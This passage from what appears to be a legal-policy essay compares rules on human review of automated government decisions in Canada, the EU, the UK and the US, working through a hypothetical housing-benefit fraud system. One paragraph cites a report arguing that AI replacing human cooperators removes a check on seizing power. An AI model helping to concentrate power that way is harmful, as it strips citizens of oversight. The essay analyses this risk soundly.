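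The first is procedural fairness, the common-law duty to give people a fair process before making a decision that affects them. In *Baker* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held that this duty is more demanding when the decision matters more to the person. The directive's definition of procedural fairness adopts the same idea. The claimant could argue that losing her main income is serious enough to require a person to read her file, and that the department's own Level III rating supports her. This is a good argument, but the judge decides what fairness requires and might accept software that considered all her evidence and gave proper reasons.

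Her second argument is legitimate expectations. If a public body makes a clear, unambiguous and unqualified promise about its procedure, a court can hold it to that promise. In *Agraira* (2013), the Supreme Court found that published immigration guidelines had created such an expectation, although the government had met it. The claimant doesn't have to prove she relied on the promise.

The directive's wording helps both sides. Under its table for Levels III and IV, "the final decision must be made by a human", which is a very clear promise. But subsection 6.3.11, which makes the table binding, requires systems to allow human intervention "when appropriate, as prescribed in Appendix C". The government could argue that this qualifies the promise, or that the directive only instructs senior civil servants and makes no promise to the public. The first argument seems weak, because the table specifies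 when intervention is appropriate. The second is more serious, although the immigration guidelines in *Agraira* were also instructions to officials.

Even if she wins on this ground, the doctrine protects only procedure. The court can order an official to decide her claim, but it can't award her the benefit merely because she expected it. Her expectation also depends on the department's own rating of its system. The directive doesn't require a human decision at Level II, so if the department scored its system too low, she would have no promise of one to rely on.

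The third argument is that the refusal is unreasonable. Canadian courts treat published guidelines as useful evidence of what a reasonable decision looks like, but not as binding rules. An unexplained departure from the directive would therefore count against the department. But judges concentrate on the reasons for the outcome, as they did in the Chinook cases. If the software's refusal gives the correct reason, that she worked too many hours to qualify, a court may find it reasonable even though no official was involved.

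Someone refused benefits by an automated system might have a stronger argument under the benefits statute itself. If the statute gives the decision to "the Minister" and doesn't provide for automation, they can argue that nobody with the legal power to refuse them has done so. The immigration act removes this argument for visa applicants by expressly permitting automated decisions.

None of the Chinook rulings was decided on the basis of the directive, so these arguments remain largely untested. DLA Piper's *How artificial intelligence will change administrative law* (2023) used American cases as examples of challenges to decisions involving AI. *Fair process* (2025), a thesis on automated decisions in Canadian immigration, finds that courts have struggled to review them for procedural fairness. It recommends putting procedural protections into the immigration act, with the aim of "getting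 it right the first time". The claimant in the example would then not have to persuade a judge that an internal instruction had created a promise to her.

### Quebec's right and Ontario's framework

Quebec has a statutory right of this kind, though a modest one. Section 65.2 of its act on public bodies' documents and personal information has applied since September 2023. It covers decisions that a public body bases exclusively on automated processing of personal information. The body must tell the person about the automation no later than when it announces the decision. If she asks, it must also tell her which personal information it used and the main reasons and factors behind the decision. It must let her present observations to a staff member who is in a position to review the decision.

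That last requirement makes the test of authority part of the statute, since a receptionist who can only take notes wouldn't satisfy it. But Quebec doesn't prohibit automated refusals or require an official to decide the serious ones. A person who loses a provincial benefit gets a review only if she asks for one after the decision. Section 65.2 also doesn't apply if an official took part in the decision, so a public body might try to avoid it by adding a token reviewer.

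For a serious decision, the federal directive requires more human involvement than Quebec's act but gives the person affected less power to insist on it. Quebec's cabinet can't repeal section 65.2 of the act on its own, and the province's privacy commission, the Commission d'accès à l'information, can investigate a breach of that section.

Ontario's Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, passed in November 2024, is a statute that works more like executive policy. It provides for public bodies to inform people about their use of AI, manage the risks and have a person oversee the system. But these duties apply only to the bodies and uses that the government names in regulations, which also set much of what the duties require. The act alone therefore doesn't establish whether a person must oversee a particular system.

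The legislature has debated the general idea of human oversight and left ministers to decide when it applies. This makes the rules easy to adjust as technology changes, but it gives up much of the benefit of a statute. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal objected to a similar arrangement when it struck down the minister's power to set the rules for jobseeker profiling.

### Two American memoranda

The United States shows what can happen to executive policy when the government changes. In March 2024, under President Biden, OMB issued memorandum M-24-10, which the Federation of American Scientists describes as a government-wide framework with risk assessments, safeguards and a clear waiver process. President Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and within days ordered OMB to revise it. OMB issued the replacement, M-25-21, on 3 April, less than eleven weeks after the inauguration.

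| Provision | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses covered | AI that affects people's rights or safety, as two categories | A single category of "high-impact" AI |
| Human oversight | Agencies identify decisions that AI may not make without additional human oversight | Agencies provide oversight and intervention suited to the use |
| Appeal | Human consideration and a possible remedy, where practicable | Human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate |
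| Choosing a person instead of AI | An opt-out from some uses, where practicable | No equivalent minimum practice |
| Notice after a harmful decision | Agencies notify people whom AI has negatively affected | No equivalent minimum practice |
| Deadline for the minimum practices | 1 December 2024, with extensions possible | April 2026 |

High-impact uses of AI by federal agencies still need testing before launch, impact assessments, monitoring and "meaningful opportunities for human intervention", according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* reports that agencies must also stop or pause high-impact AI that doesn't meet the minimum requirements, and publish any waivers with a justification.

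"Continuity" fairly describes the oversight rules, but it understates what the people affected lost. With the opt-out, a claimant could sometimes have asked for a person instead of AI before the agency decided. Under M-25-21, she has to wait for a refusal and then appeal. Individual notice was also lost, so someone who doesn't know that AI contributed to her refusal may not think to challenge it. The new deadline also gave agencies another year to adopt practices that had been due four months earlier.

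Waivers are easier to get than in Canada. The chief AI officer who can waive a minimum practice works for the agency that wants to use the software, whereas a Canadian department has to persuade a central board. The publication requirement helps only if journalists and advocacy groups notice a waiver and object to it.

In the American system, the requirement to report AI uses rests on statute, which is firmer than executive policy. In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), OMB told agencies that because of this statute they couldn't leave ordinary commercial AI products out of their reports entirely. OMB considered a separate entry for every such product impracticable, so it let agencies certify these uses on a form by 22 December 2025. Agencies still had to report individually each use that met the definition of high-impact in M-25-21.

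Congress has thus required agencies to list their AI, and an administration can simplify the list but not abolish it. The duty to provide human review has no comparable protection, and a claimant can't normally sue to enforce an OMB memorandum. A welfare recipient's best protection is a constitutional right that OMB can't withdraw. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution entitles welfare recipients to a hearing before the state ends their payments.

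### How the UK rewrote Article 22

A legislature can also remove a safeguard from a statute. After leaving the EU, the UK kept Article 22 and its general ban on solely automated decisions in its own version of the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025, and ministers were to bring it into force in stages, according to the British government's *Data Use and Access Act 2025*. The timetable in Magrath's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* shows that Section 80, on automated decisions, took effect on 5 February 2026.

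Section 80 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes this as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive framework that relies on safeguards. The new rules don't apply retroactively. Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* explains that the old restriction remains for significant decisions based wholly or partly on sensitive data.

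For example, a British council that wants software to refuse housing support on the basis of income and rent no longer has to fit the decision into one of Article 22's three exceptions, though it still needs a legal power to run the scheme and a lawful basis for using the data. The restriction continues to apply if the software also uses a medical report. A disabled tenant whose application includes such a report could therefore have more protection than a neighbour whose application is otherwise identical, even if both contain the same income error.

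The safeguards are similar to those in the EU. *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a guide from Northern Ireland's business advice service, lists them as information about significant decisions, a chance to make representations and challenge the decision, and human intervention. They also apply to public bodies, so the British text is clearer in one respect than the EU's, which doesn't spell out a right to human intervention where a law authorises the automated decision. But, as in the EU, the council has to have a person intervene only if the tenant asks.

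The police may skip the safeguards for limited reasons, such as protecting national security or avoiding the obstruction of an inquiry, if they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable with meaningful human involvement. This guarantees a review that the suspect doesn't have to request, but the review may come too late if the original decision led to an arrest.

The act's Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation when there is, or isn't, meaningful human involvement in a decision. Both houses of Parliament must approve the regulations but can't amend them. Ministers could raise the standard, for example by providing that a review doesn't count if the official hasn't opened the claimant's documents. They could also lower it by providing that a one-minute check of a summary does count. Decisions checked in this way would then fall outside Articles 22A to 22C, and claimants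 would lose their right to human intervention because the law would treat them as having already had it.

There is a reasonable argument for a power to define "meaningful" by regulation, because the word is vague, public bodies want to know what they have to do, and litigation is a slow way to find out. But the definition determines whether the other safeguards apply at all, so it is strange to leave it to the government whose decisions they restrain. Regulations that could only add requirements would have given public bodies the same clarity with much less risk.

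The Information Commissioner, who enforces the law, has also drafted guidance, and Hogan Lovells (2026) reported that the consultation on it would run from 31 March to 29 May 2026. Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* (2026) reports that regulations in force since 12 May also require the Commissioner to prepare a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Neither the guidance nor the code can override ministers' regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

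### The proposal to rewrite the EU's Article 22

The EU is considering a smaller change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. Its version of GDPR Article 22 would have replaced the "right not to be subject to" solely automated decisions with a rule that such decisions "may be" made only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents.

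EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, criticised this as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The criticism is only partly right, because the list of exceptions would have stayed closed and an automated decision outside it would still have been unlawful. But courts interpret a provision partly by how the legislature frames it, so a company could have argued that the new wording reflected a more relaxed attitude on the legislature's part.

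The contract exception would have changed more. Under the current text, a company whose staff could easily assess applications by hand has trouble showing that automation is "necessary". The Commission wanted the exception to apply whether or not a person could have made the decision. The change mostly concerns private firms, but it could also affect a city-owned housing company that uses software to choose tenants, because a lease is a contract.

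The proposal then went to the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments. The Council's first compromise text, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), is dated 20 February. In its March *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22's structure.

A narrower amendment returned in April. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on the second compromise, explains that the new text "preserves the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions". The amendment still made the contract exception easier to use. A recital in the June draft negotiating mandate, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), allows a company to automate a decision even when a person could have made it. If several automated methods would work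 equally well, the company should choose the least intrusive.

The June draft still omits human intervention for decisions authorised by law, which is the most important gap for people who deal with public bodies. Writing the SCHUFA requirement into the article would have simplified the law, because a benefits office could have read its duty in the regulation instead of piecing it together from a recital and a judgment about credit scores.

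National ambassadors were due to approve the mandate in the summer, but Il Sole 24 Ore reported that the item disappeared from their agenda and passed to the incoming Irish presidency. The Council of the EU announced an agreement on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reports but doesn't mention Article 22, so the June wording is the best available guide to what the governments want.

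The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, after which the two institutions will negotiate. Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. National leaders had wanted a deal on the whole package by the end of 2026. Until the new text takes effect, Article 22 applies unchanged.

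### The case for policy

The best argument for executive policy is that it can take effect while a legislature is still debating. Canadian departments have had to follow the directive since April 2020. The EU has postponed the AI Act's human oversight duties for public systems by 16 months, to December 2027.

Policy can also include detail that would be awkward in a statute. The Canadian directive requires departments that buy proprietary software to keep the right to access and test it for an audit, investigation or court case, and to let outsiders review it. Departments must also publish government-owned custom source code, with exceptions for secrets and other protected information. Article 22 contains nothing so specific, although a reviewer or court may need this access to find out why a system refused someone.

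Another advantage of the directive is that the Treasury Board Secretariat reviews it every two years and can correct a bad rule fairly quickly. Article 22 has had the same wording since 2016, and the CJEU did not settle whether it was a prohibition until December 2023.

The directive's wide scope is a weaker argument for executive policy. It covers systems that Article 22 and the AI Act leave out, but a legislature could adopt the same definitions. Policy also has limits that only a legislature can remove. The Treasury Board can't bring the Canada Revenue Agency under the directive on its own, because the agency's statute keeps it outside. The directive does allow agencies and Crown corporations (state-owned companies) to sign agreements adopting its requirements, but the agencies that most need supervision may be the least willing to sign.

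Governments may also accept a stricter rule if they know they can loosen it later. That could help explain why Canada requires a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, while the AI Act mostly requires only that a human be able to intervene. If so, an attempt to turn the whole directive into a statute might produce weaker requirements.

### The case for statute

The American and British examples both ended in weaker protection, but at different speeds. OMB replaced its memorandum less than eleven weeks after the new president took office. In Britain, a Conservative government proposed a similar rewrite of Article 22 in July 2022, but its bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. A Labour government then introduced a new bill, and the old prohibition stayed in force until the change took effect in February 2026, more than three and a half years after the first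 attempt.

However, the legal footing didn't determine how much the rules changed. Most of the American rules on oversight and appeals survived a change of president although they rested on executive policy, while Parliament removed the general British prohibition, which was statutory. Two examples can't support a general rule, especially since the American memorandum was weaker to begin with, but they suggest that a statute is more likely to delay a determined government than to stop it.

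Delay is useful because it gives claimants' groups, regulators and officials time to object to a specific text. In the EU, the Commission's wording for Article 22 became public in November 2025, and by February the governments had apparently dropped its structural changes. The process was not very open, since the Council worked through five compromise texts between January and June, several of them in documents meant for limited circulation. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from June, also records that many governments were troubled by the lack of an impact assessment. But a majority of governments and the Parliament still have to agree, whereas the Treasury Board could by itself remove its rule on human decisions.

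The other advantage of statute is that the person affected can rely on it directly. Someone in the EU can invoke Article 22 before a regulator or a court, while a Canadian claimant has to persuade a judge that an instruction to civil servants supports her case. This difference remains even if the government never changes the policy, and it probably matters more to most claimants than durability.

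Canada could get these benefits and keep the directive. Parliament could require an official to make the final decision before the government refuses or withdraws something as important as a disability benefit, and allow a court to set aside a decision made without that official. The scoring questions, training and peer review could stay in the directive, where the Secretariat can revise them. The statute would have to name the types of decision it covers, because if it applied only to "Level III and IV systems", the government could still remove the need for an official by changing the scoring questions.

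## One benefits system under the three regimes

Suppose a government benefits office pays housing benefit to 600,000 households and compares each household's declared income with its tax records once a year. The office's software flags 120,000 households for suspected undeclared income, and a flag can lead the office to suspend the benefit. The office could build this system in at least three ways.

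The simplest version of the system suspends payments automatically. Staff believe from experience that a household is probably hiding something if its tax record shows at least 15% more income than it declared. A programmer turns this belief into a fixed rule, and the software applies it, stops the payments and sends the letter.

A model trained on past fraud investigations scores each household from 0 to 100. If the score is above 80, a clerk sees the message "suspend: probable undeclared income", and the payments stop only if she confirms the suspension.

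Automatic renewal uses the same model to approve claims. Households with low scores get the benefit for another year without an official looking at their files. The other 120,000 files go to officials, who see neither a score nor a recommendation and decide whether to suspend the benefit. Payments continue until they decide.

The table compares a Canadian federal department with a public body in the EU. It assumes that the Canadian system is at least Level II and that the AI Act's high-risk duties, due in December 2027, already apply.

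| Version | Regime | Does it apply? | Must a person decide? | What must that person be able to do? | What can the claimant demand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic suspension | Canada's directive | Yes | Only at Levels III and IV | Make the final decision | An explanation and any existing route of appeal |
| Automatic suspension | GDPR Article 22 | Yes | No, if a law authorises the automation | Reconsider and change the decision on request | Human intervention, a chance to give her side and contest the decision, and an explanation |
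| Automatic suspension | AI Act | No | No | Nothing | Nothing |
| Confirmed score | Canada's directive | Yes | Only at Levels III and IV | Make the final decision | An explanation and any existing route of appeal |
| Confirmed score | GDPR Article 22 | Only if the clerk's role is a token one | Yes, unless a law authorises the automation | Consider all the relevant data and change the outcome | If it applies, the same as for automatic suspension; if not, an ordinary appeal |
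| Confirmed score | AI Act | Yes, as a high-risk system | No | Understand, disregard and override the score, and stop the system | Notice, and an explanation of the score's role |
| Automatic renewal | Canada's directive | Yes | Only at Levels III and IV, but there even for renewals | Make the final decision | An explanation of a suspension and any existing route of appeal |
| Automatic renewal | GDPR Article 22 | Probably to renewals, but not to suspensions that officials really examine | Not for renewals, if a law authorises the automation | Reconsider a renewal on request | For a renewal, the same as for automatic suspension; for a suspension, an ordinary appeal |
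| Automatic renewal | AI Act | Yes, as a high-risk system | No | Understand, disregard and override the output, and stop the system | Notice, and an explanation of a suspension if it was based on the output |

### Automatic suspension and the AI Act

The AI Act doesn't apply to the version with the least human involvement, because people wrote the 15% rule. The office could avoid the Act by replacing its model with a cruder rule that produces more errors.

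Canada's directive covers the rule only because it came from the staff's judgment. If the benefits statute itself required suspension at a 15% difference, the department could argue that the software only applied a legislated rule and was outside the directive too. A legislature that wrote a harsh and simple rule into law could remove the system from two of the three regimes. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply, and the statute would have to guarantee human intervention to anyone who asked for it.

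Even if the directive applies, it might not require an official to decide each case, because mitigation points can move a system with a raw score of 90 from Level III to Level II. The Government of Canada lists a maximum mitigation score of 77 instead of 75 in the May 2026 version of its assessment tool, so the move to Level II now takes 62 points rather than 60. The software may suspend all 120,000 households by itself if it has 62 points, but an official has to decide every case if it has fewer.

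### The confirmed score

The AI Act's high-risk list exempts fraud detection in its entry on credit scoring, but not in its entry on public benefits, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*. The benefits entry mentions granting, reducing, revoking and reclaiming benefits but not suspending them, so a supplier could argue that suspending them is not covered. The European Commission's page of examples, *Essential Services*, leaves little room for this argument because it treats software that flags possible benefit fraud for a case handler as high-risk, on the grounds that a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal.

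Under the GDPR, the result depends on what the clerk does. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), sets out a test that begins with whether the person has the authority or the assigned task to change the outcome. A clerk whose only job is to press "confirm" would fail this part. A clerk who may clear a household but never has time to open its file would pass, but could still have no real influence. In both cases the score is probably the decision, and the office needs a law that authorises it.

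Article 22 gives the claimant a right to have someone else look at her case if the clerk only glances at the score, but not if the clerk examines the file properly, because she has then already had a human decision. That is reasonable when the examination was good, but she can't easily tell how carefully the clerk reviewed her case.

The claimant should get an explanation either way. She can use Article 15 of the GDPR if the clerk's role was a token one, or Article 86 of the AI Act if it was real. The right in the European Commission's *Article 86* applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. To refuse her under one law, the office would have to make an argument that helps her under the other.

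The result in Canada is the same whether a clerk confirms the score or the system suspends benefits automatically, because the directive also covers partial automation. At Level II, a department could dismiss the clerks who confirm scores without breaching the rule on human involvement, although it would have to update its impact assessment.

### Automatic renewal

Automatic renewal is the version most favourable to claimants, but at Levels III and IV it breaches Canada's directive, because the rule on final decisions has no exception for decisions in the claimant's favour. To comply, the department would need officials to approve the 480,000 renewals as well as decide the 120,000 flagged cases, which would leave them less time for the files that most need it.

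The Dutch data protection authority's view that favourable decisions can fall under Article 22 is easier to understand when the software approves a benefit but gets the amount wrong. Under the earlier formula, the benefit pays 60% of the rent above a quarter of the household's income. If a woman earns €1,600 a month and her rent rises from €700 to €800, her benefit should rise from €180 to €240. If the software approves her renewal at €180, she loses €60 a month and has a good reason to ask for a person to review the decision.

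The AI Act covers automatic renewal because the software evaluates who is eligible. The European Commission would exclude a system that only recommends which official should assess an application, but the renewal software decides which households need no assessment.

Hiding the score keeps officials from simply following it, but could weaken the claimant's right to an explanation under Article 86, which covers only decisions made "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. The office could argue that she is not entitled to an explanation because its official never saw the output. She could reply that nobody would have considered suspending her without the high score. Her argument seems better, especially given the Commission's view of fraud flags, but no court appears to have decided the point.

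### Twenty officials or 1.3

Under the confirmed score, reviewing 120,000 flags for 15 minutes each takes 30,000 hours, which requires 20 officials working 1,500 hours a year each. At one minute per flag, the work takes 2,000 hours, or about 1.3 officials.

| Minutes per flag | Hours a year | Officials needed | Flags per official in a 7.5-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1.3 | 450 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 6.7 | 90 |
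| 15 | 30,000 | 20 | 30 |
| 30 | 60,000 | 40 | 15 |

These figures leave no time for training, meetings or difficult cases, so the real numbers would be higher. An official with 15 minutes could check which year the income figure came from and perhaps phone the claimant, while one with a minute could do little more than read the score and the name.

None of the three regimes sets a minimum time per case or a staffing level for a benefits system. The AI Act specifies a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, where two people must check each identification. Applying the same rule to benefits would double the number of reviewers needed at 15 minutes per case, from 20 to 40.

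The GDPR is the only regime under which understaffing could change whether the main rule applies. With 20 officials, the office has a good case that people make its decisions, but with 1.3, a regulator could reasonably find that the software makes them. Review time is only evidence of who decides, since 20 officials could spend their 15 minutes per case copying the score into a form. But an office could hardly show that one official considered all the relevant data in 450 cases a day.

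The small team still helps a government defend the system. *When is a decision automated*, a study of automation and fundamental rights, notes that governments often answer concerns by pointing out that the tool doesn't make the final decision, as happened with a British visa algorithm. The office could truthfully give this answer whether it had 1.3 officials or 20.

Cost explains much of the temptation to use the shorter review. If an official costs €60,000 a year, the 20 officials needed for the longer review cost €1.2 million and the 1.3 needed for the shorter one cost €80,000, a difference of €1.12 million. Suppose a wrongful suspension lasts two months and costs a household €360. The longer review would then save households as much as it added to the office's costs if it prevented another 3,111 wrongful suspensions, or 2.6% of the flags. The break-even point is probably lower, because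 a household that misses two months' rent may lose its flat. The office would have to test on its own files whether the longer review prevents that many.

The office can also shorten each review without dismissing any officials. If it lowers the threshold for a flag from 80 to 70 and the number of flags doubles to 240,000, the same 20 officials have seven and a half minutes for each flag. Changing one software setting has then halved the review time that protects each claimant. Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR expressly requires the office to hire more reviewers before making that change.

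If automatic renewal were at Level III in Canada, reviewing the other 480,000 files would take 80 more officials at 15 minutes per file, or 5.3 at one minute. A sensible department would spend one minute on a renewal and 15 on a possible suspension, which would take about 25 officials in total. The directive allows this because it treats one-minute and 15-minute decisions alike.

Time helps only if the file contains something to check. *Evolving AI based automation* (Galetta and Hofmann, 2023) describes detailed reasoning about the information and data behind a decision as a precondition for any kind of human review. An official with 15 minutes and only the number 83 would mostly have to investigate the household from scratch.

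### Reversing an output, stopping the system and refusing the policy

So far the reviewer's job has been to correct mistakes. Some people also hope she can restrain a government that wants to do harm. Whether she can depends on which of three things she does.

Reversing an output helps only the household it concerns. If reviewers cleared 10% of the flags, 12,000 households would keep their benefits and the office would still suspend benefits for 108,000. Those 12,000 might be flagged again next year unless someone corrected the records that caused the flags.

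Stopping the system, which the AI Act provides for, has a much larger effect, but the government could continue the same policy without the model. It could return to the 15% rule, which is outside the AI Act, or hire people to suspend the same households by hand.

A reviewer who refuses to carry out the policy suspends no one's benefit, even when the software is right. Suppose parliament decides that any household with more than €50 of undeclared monthly income loses its benefit for six months, and the software correctly identifies a mother who earned €60 looking after a neighbour's child. The reviewer may think the punishment absurd, but the software has made no error for her to correct, and none of the three regimes allows her to refuse.

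Restraint on policy therefore has to come mostly from elsewhere. Galetta and Hofmann argue that using these systems requires a legal basis that sets out their capabilities in relative detail. If the statute let software flag only differences above €200 a month, a minister couldn't lower the figure to €50 overnight. This would restrain the minister before any file reached a reviewer, but parliament could still lower the figure.

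Officials can still obstruct a policy without permission, but how much effect this has depends on the software's default. If suspension is automatic, payments stop even when no official acts. If a clerk must confirm the score first, payments continue until she does, so her inaction protects the household. Officials have the most leverage when renewal is automatic, because they could refuse to suspend anyone while the other 480,000 households were paid as usual, whereas a strike in an old benefits office would have hurt everyone.

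A government could remove this leverage by changing the default, for instance by letting the software suspend a household's benefits if nobody reviews its flag within ten days. At Levels III and IV this would breach Canada's directive, because no person would have made the final decision. Under the GDPR it would need an authorising law with safeguards. The AI Act wouldn't clearly prohibit it.

### Orders and reassignment

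A civil servant who refuses a lawful instruction has little legal protection. German law has an unusually clear procedure for an official who doubts an order's legality. She must raise her doubts with her superior and, if the superior insists, with the next one up. If that person confirms the order, she has to carry it out and is no longer responsible for its lawfulness. The exceptions are orders that violate human dignity or that she can recognise as an offence. Suspending the mother's benefit for six months might be unconstitutional, but probably not obviously enough to justify a refusal.

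Canada expects similar obedience. Its values and ethics code requires public servants to carry out their leaders' lawful decisions loyally. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's November 2024 draft added this code to the directive's list of related policies. In *Fraser* (1985), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the dismissal of a tax official who had campaigned against government policies, but accepted that public servants may speak out against illegal acts or policies that endanger people's life, health or safety. That exception might apply when a family is about to lose its home. But *Fraser* concerned public criticism, and an official who also refuses to do the work has a weaker position.

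Dismissal is slow and may attract attention, so a manager who wants compliant reviewers is more likely to reassign the difficult ones. The AI Act requires reviewers to have authority, but it doesn't entitle a particular official to remain a reviewer. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. This protects a clerk from retaliation for reporting that her office has no working override function, but not for clearing households because she thinks the policy is cruel.

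Some officials will resign instead. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished leaving an organisation from staying to complain, and argued that leaving can weaken internal complaints because the most dissatisfied people go first. If three of the 20 reviewers resign over the €50 rule, the office can replace them with people who don't mind it.

Most dissent by officials is quieter than this. Rosemary O'Leary's *The Ethics of Dissent* describes "guerrilla government", in which career officials work against their superiors' wishes, often in secret. Lipsky's hospital doctors did something similar when they listed outpatients as awaiting admission. Detailed logs make this harder, because they expose a clerk who clears every mother with €60 of undeclared income as well as one who approves 450 suspensions a day. An agency can't easily hold reviewers accountable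 for their errors and also leave them free to resist in secret, and for ordinary benefits work the accountability probably matters more.

### Review in a few hands

Before automation, an office that spent an hour a year on each household would have needed 400 officials for 600,000 households. If a tenth of them refused to apply the €50 rule, the government would have had to discipline or replace 40 people in many different towns. If a tenth of the 20 reviewers refused, it would have to discipline or replace two. If each review took one minute, one person could do almost all the reviewing, and a manager could replace that person in an afternoon.

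*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes a related argument about much graver abuses. Leaders who seized power in the past needed many people to cooperate, and AI that can replace those people removes this check. Similarly, each benefits official whom automation replaces is one fewer person who has to be willing to go along with a policy.

A small team can have advantages over a large one. Twenty people in one building can compare notes and notice that the same rule is harming hundreds of households, which 400 scattered caseworkers might miss. If the government can't replace them quickly, they may also have more influence than 20 ordinary caseworkers, because all the suspensions pass through them. But this influence depends on job security and on a default that keeps payments going, and none of the three regimes guarantees both. It could also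 be used against those households, since a minister who appoints 20 loyal reviewers controls every flagged case.

Levitina argues that governance should include criteria for reviewers' moral character as well as their competence and knowledge. The character criteria are more relevant to restraint than to correcting income figures. They are also difficult to apply safely, because the government judging reviewers' character would probably be the one whose policies they might resist.

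### The case for prompt execution

The opposing view is that officials shouldn't restrain an elected government at all. Voters chose the parliament that passed the €50 rule, and they can't vote out a reviewer. Max Weber took this position in his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*. He argued that a civil servant may object to an order, but if her superior insists, her honour lies in carrying it out as conscientiously as if she agreed with it. Responsibility for the policy then belongs to the politician, whom the public can remove.

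This is a strong argument because officials resist good policies as well as bad ones. The Boston housing staff who hid vacancies were resisting racial integration, and a system that left them no room to do so would have been better for the families they turned away. Resistance also means the law is applied unequally. If half of the 20 reviewers secretly ignored the €50 rule, the mother's benefit would depend on whose queue her file reached. Delay also harms new claimants, who must wait for money that parliament has already granted them.

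The argument is much weaker when the policy is unlawful. A government is entitled to have the law executed promptly, and an official who checks whether a suspension is legal and factually correct helps to execute it. Prompt execution also made the strict Dutch repayment policy so harmful, because families had lost their money long before the highest administrative court changed its position.

A legislature could impose some restraint without giving reviewers a veto. For example, the benefits statute could pause all suspensions if reviewers and appeal bodies reversed more than 5% of them in a month, and require a report to parliament before they resumed. With 10,000 flags a month, the pause would begin after about 500 reversals. Officials would not have to disobey anyone, and the government would have little reason to complain of obstruction because parliament had set the limit. Reviewers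 who opposed the policy might reverse correct suspensions to trigger the pause, so an outside body would need to check a sample of their decisions.

Such a pause would work well against a faulty model or an outdated tax record. It wouldn't help the mother who earned €60, because the flag was correct and reviewers would have nothing to reverse.
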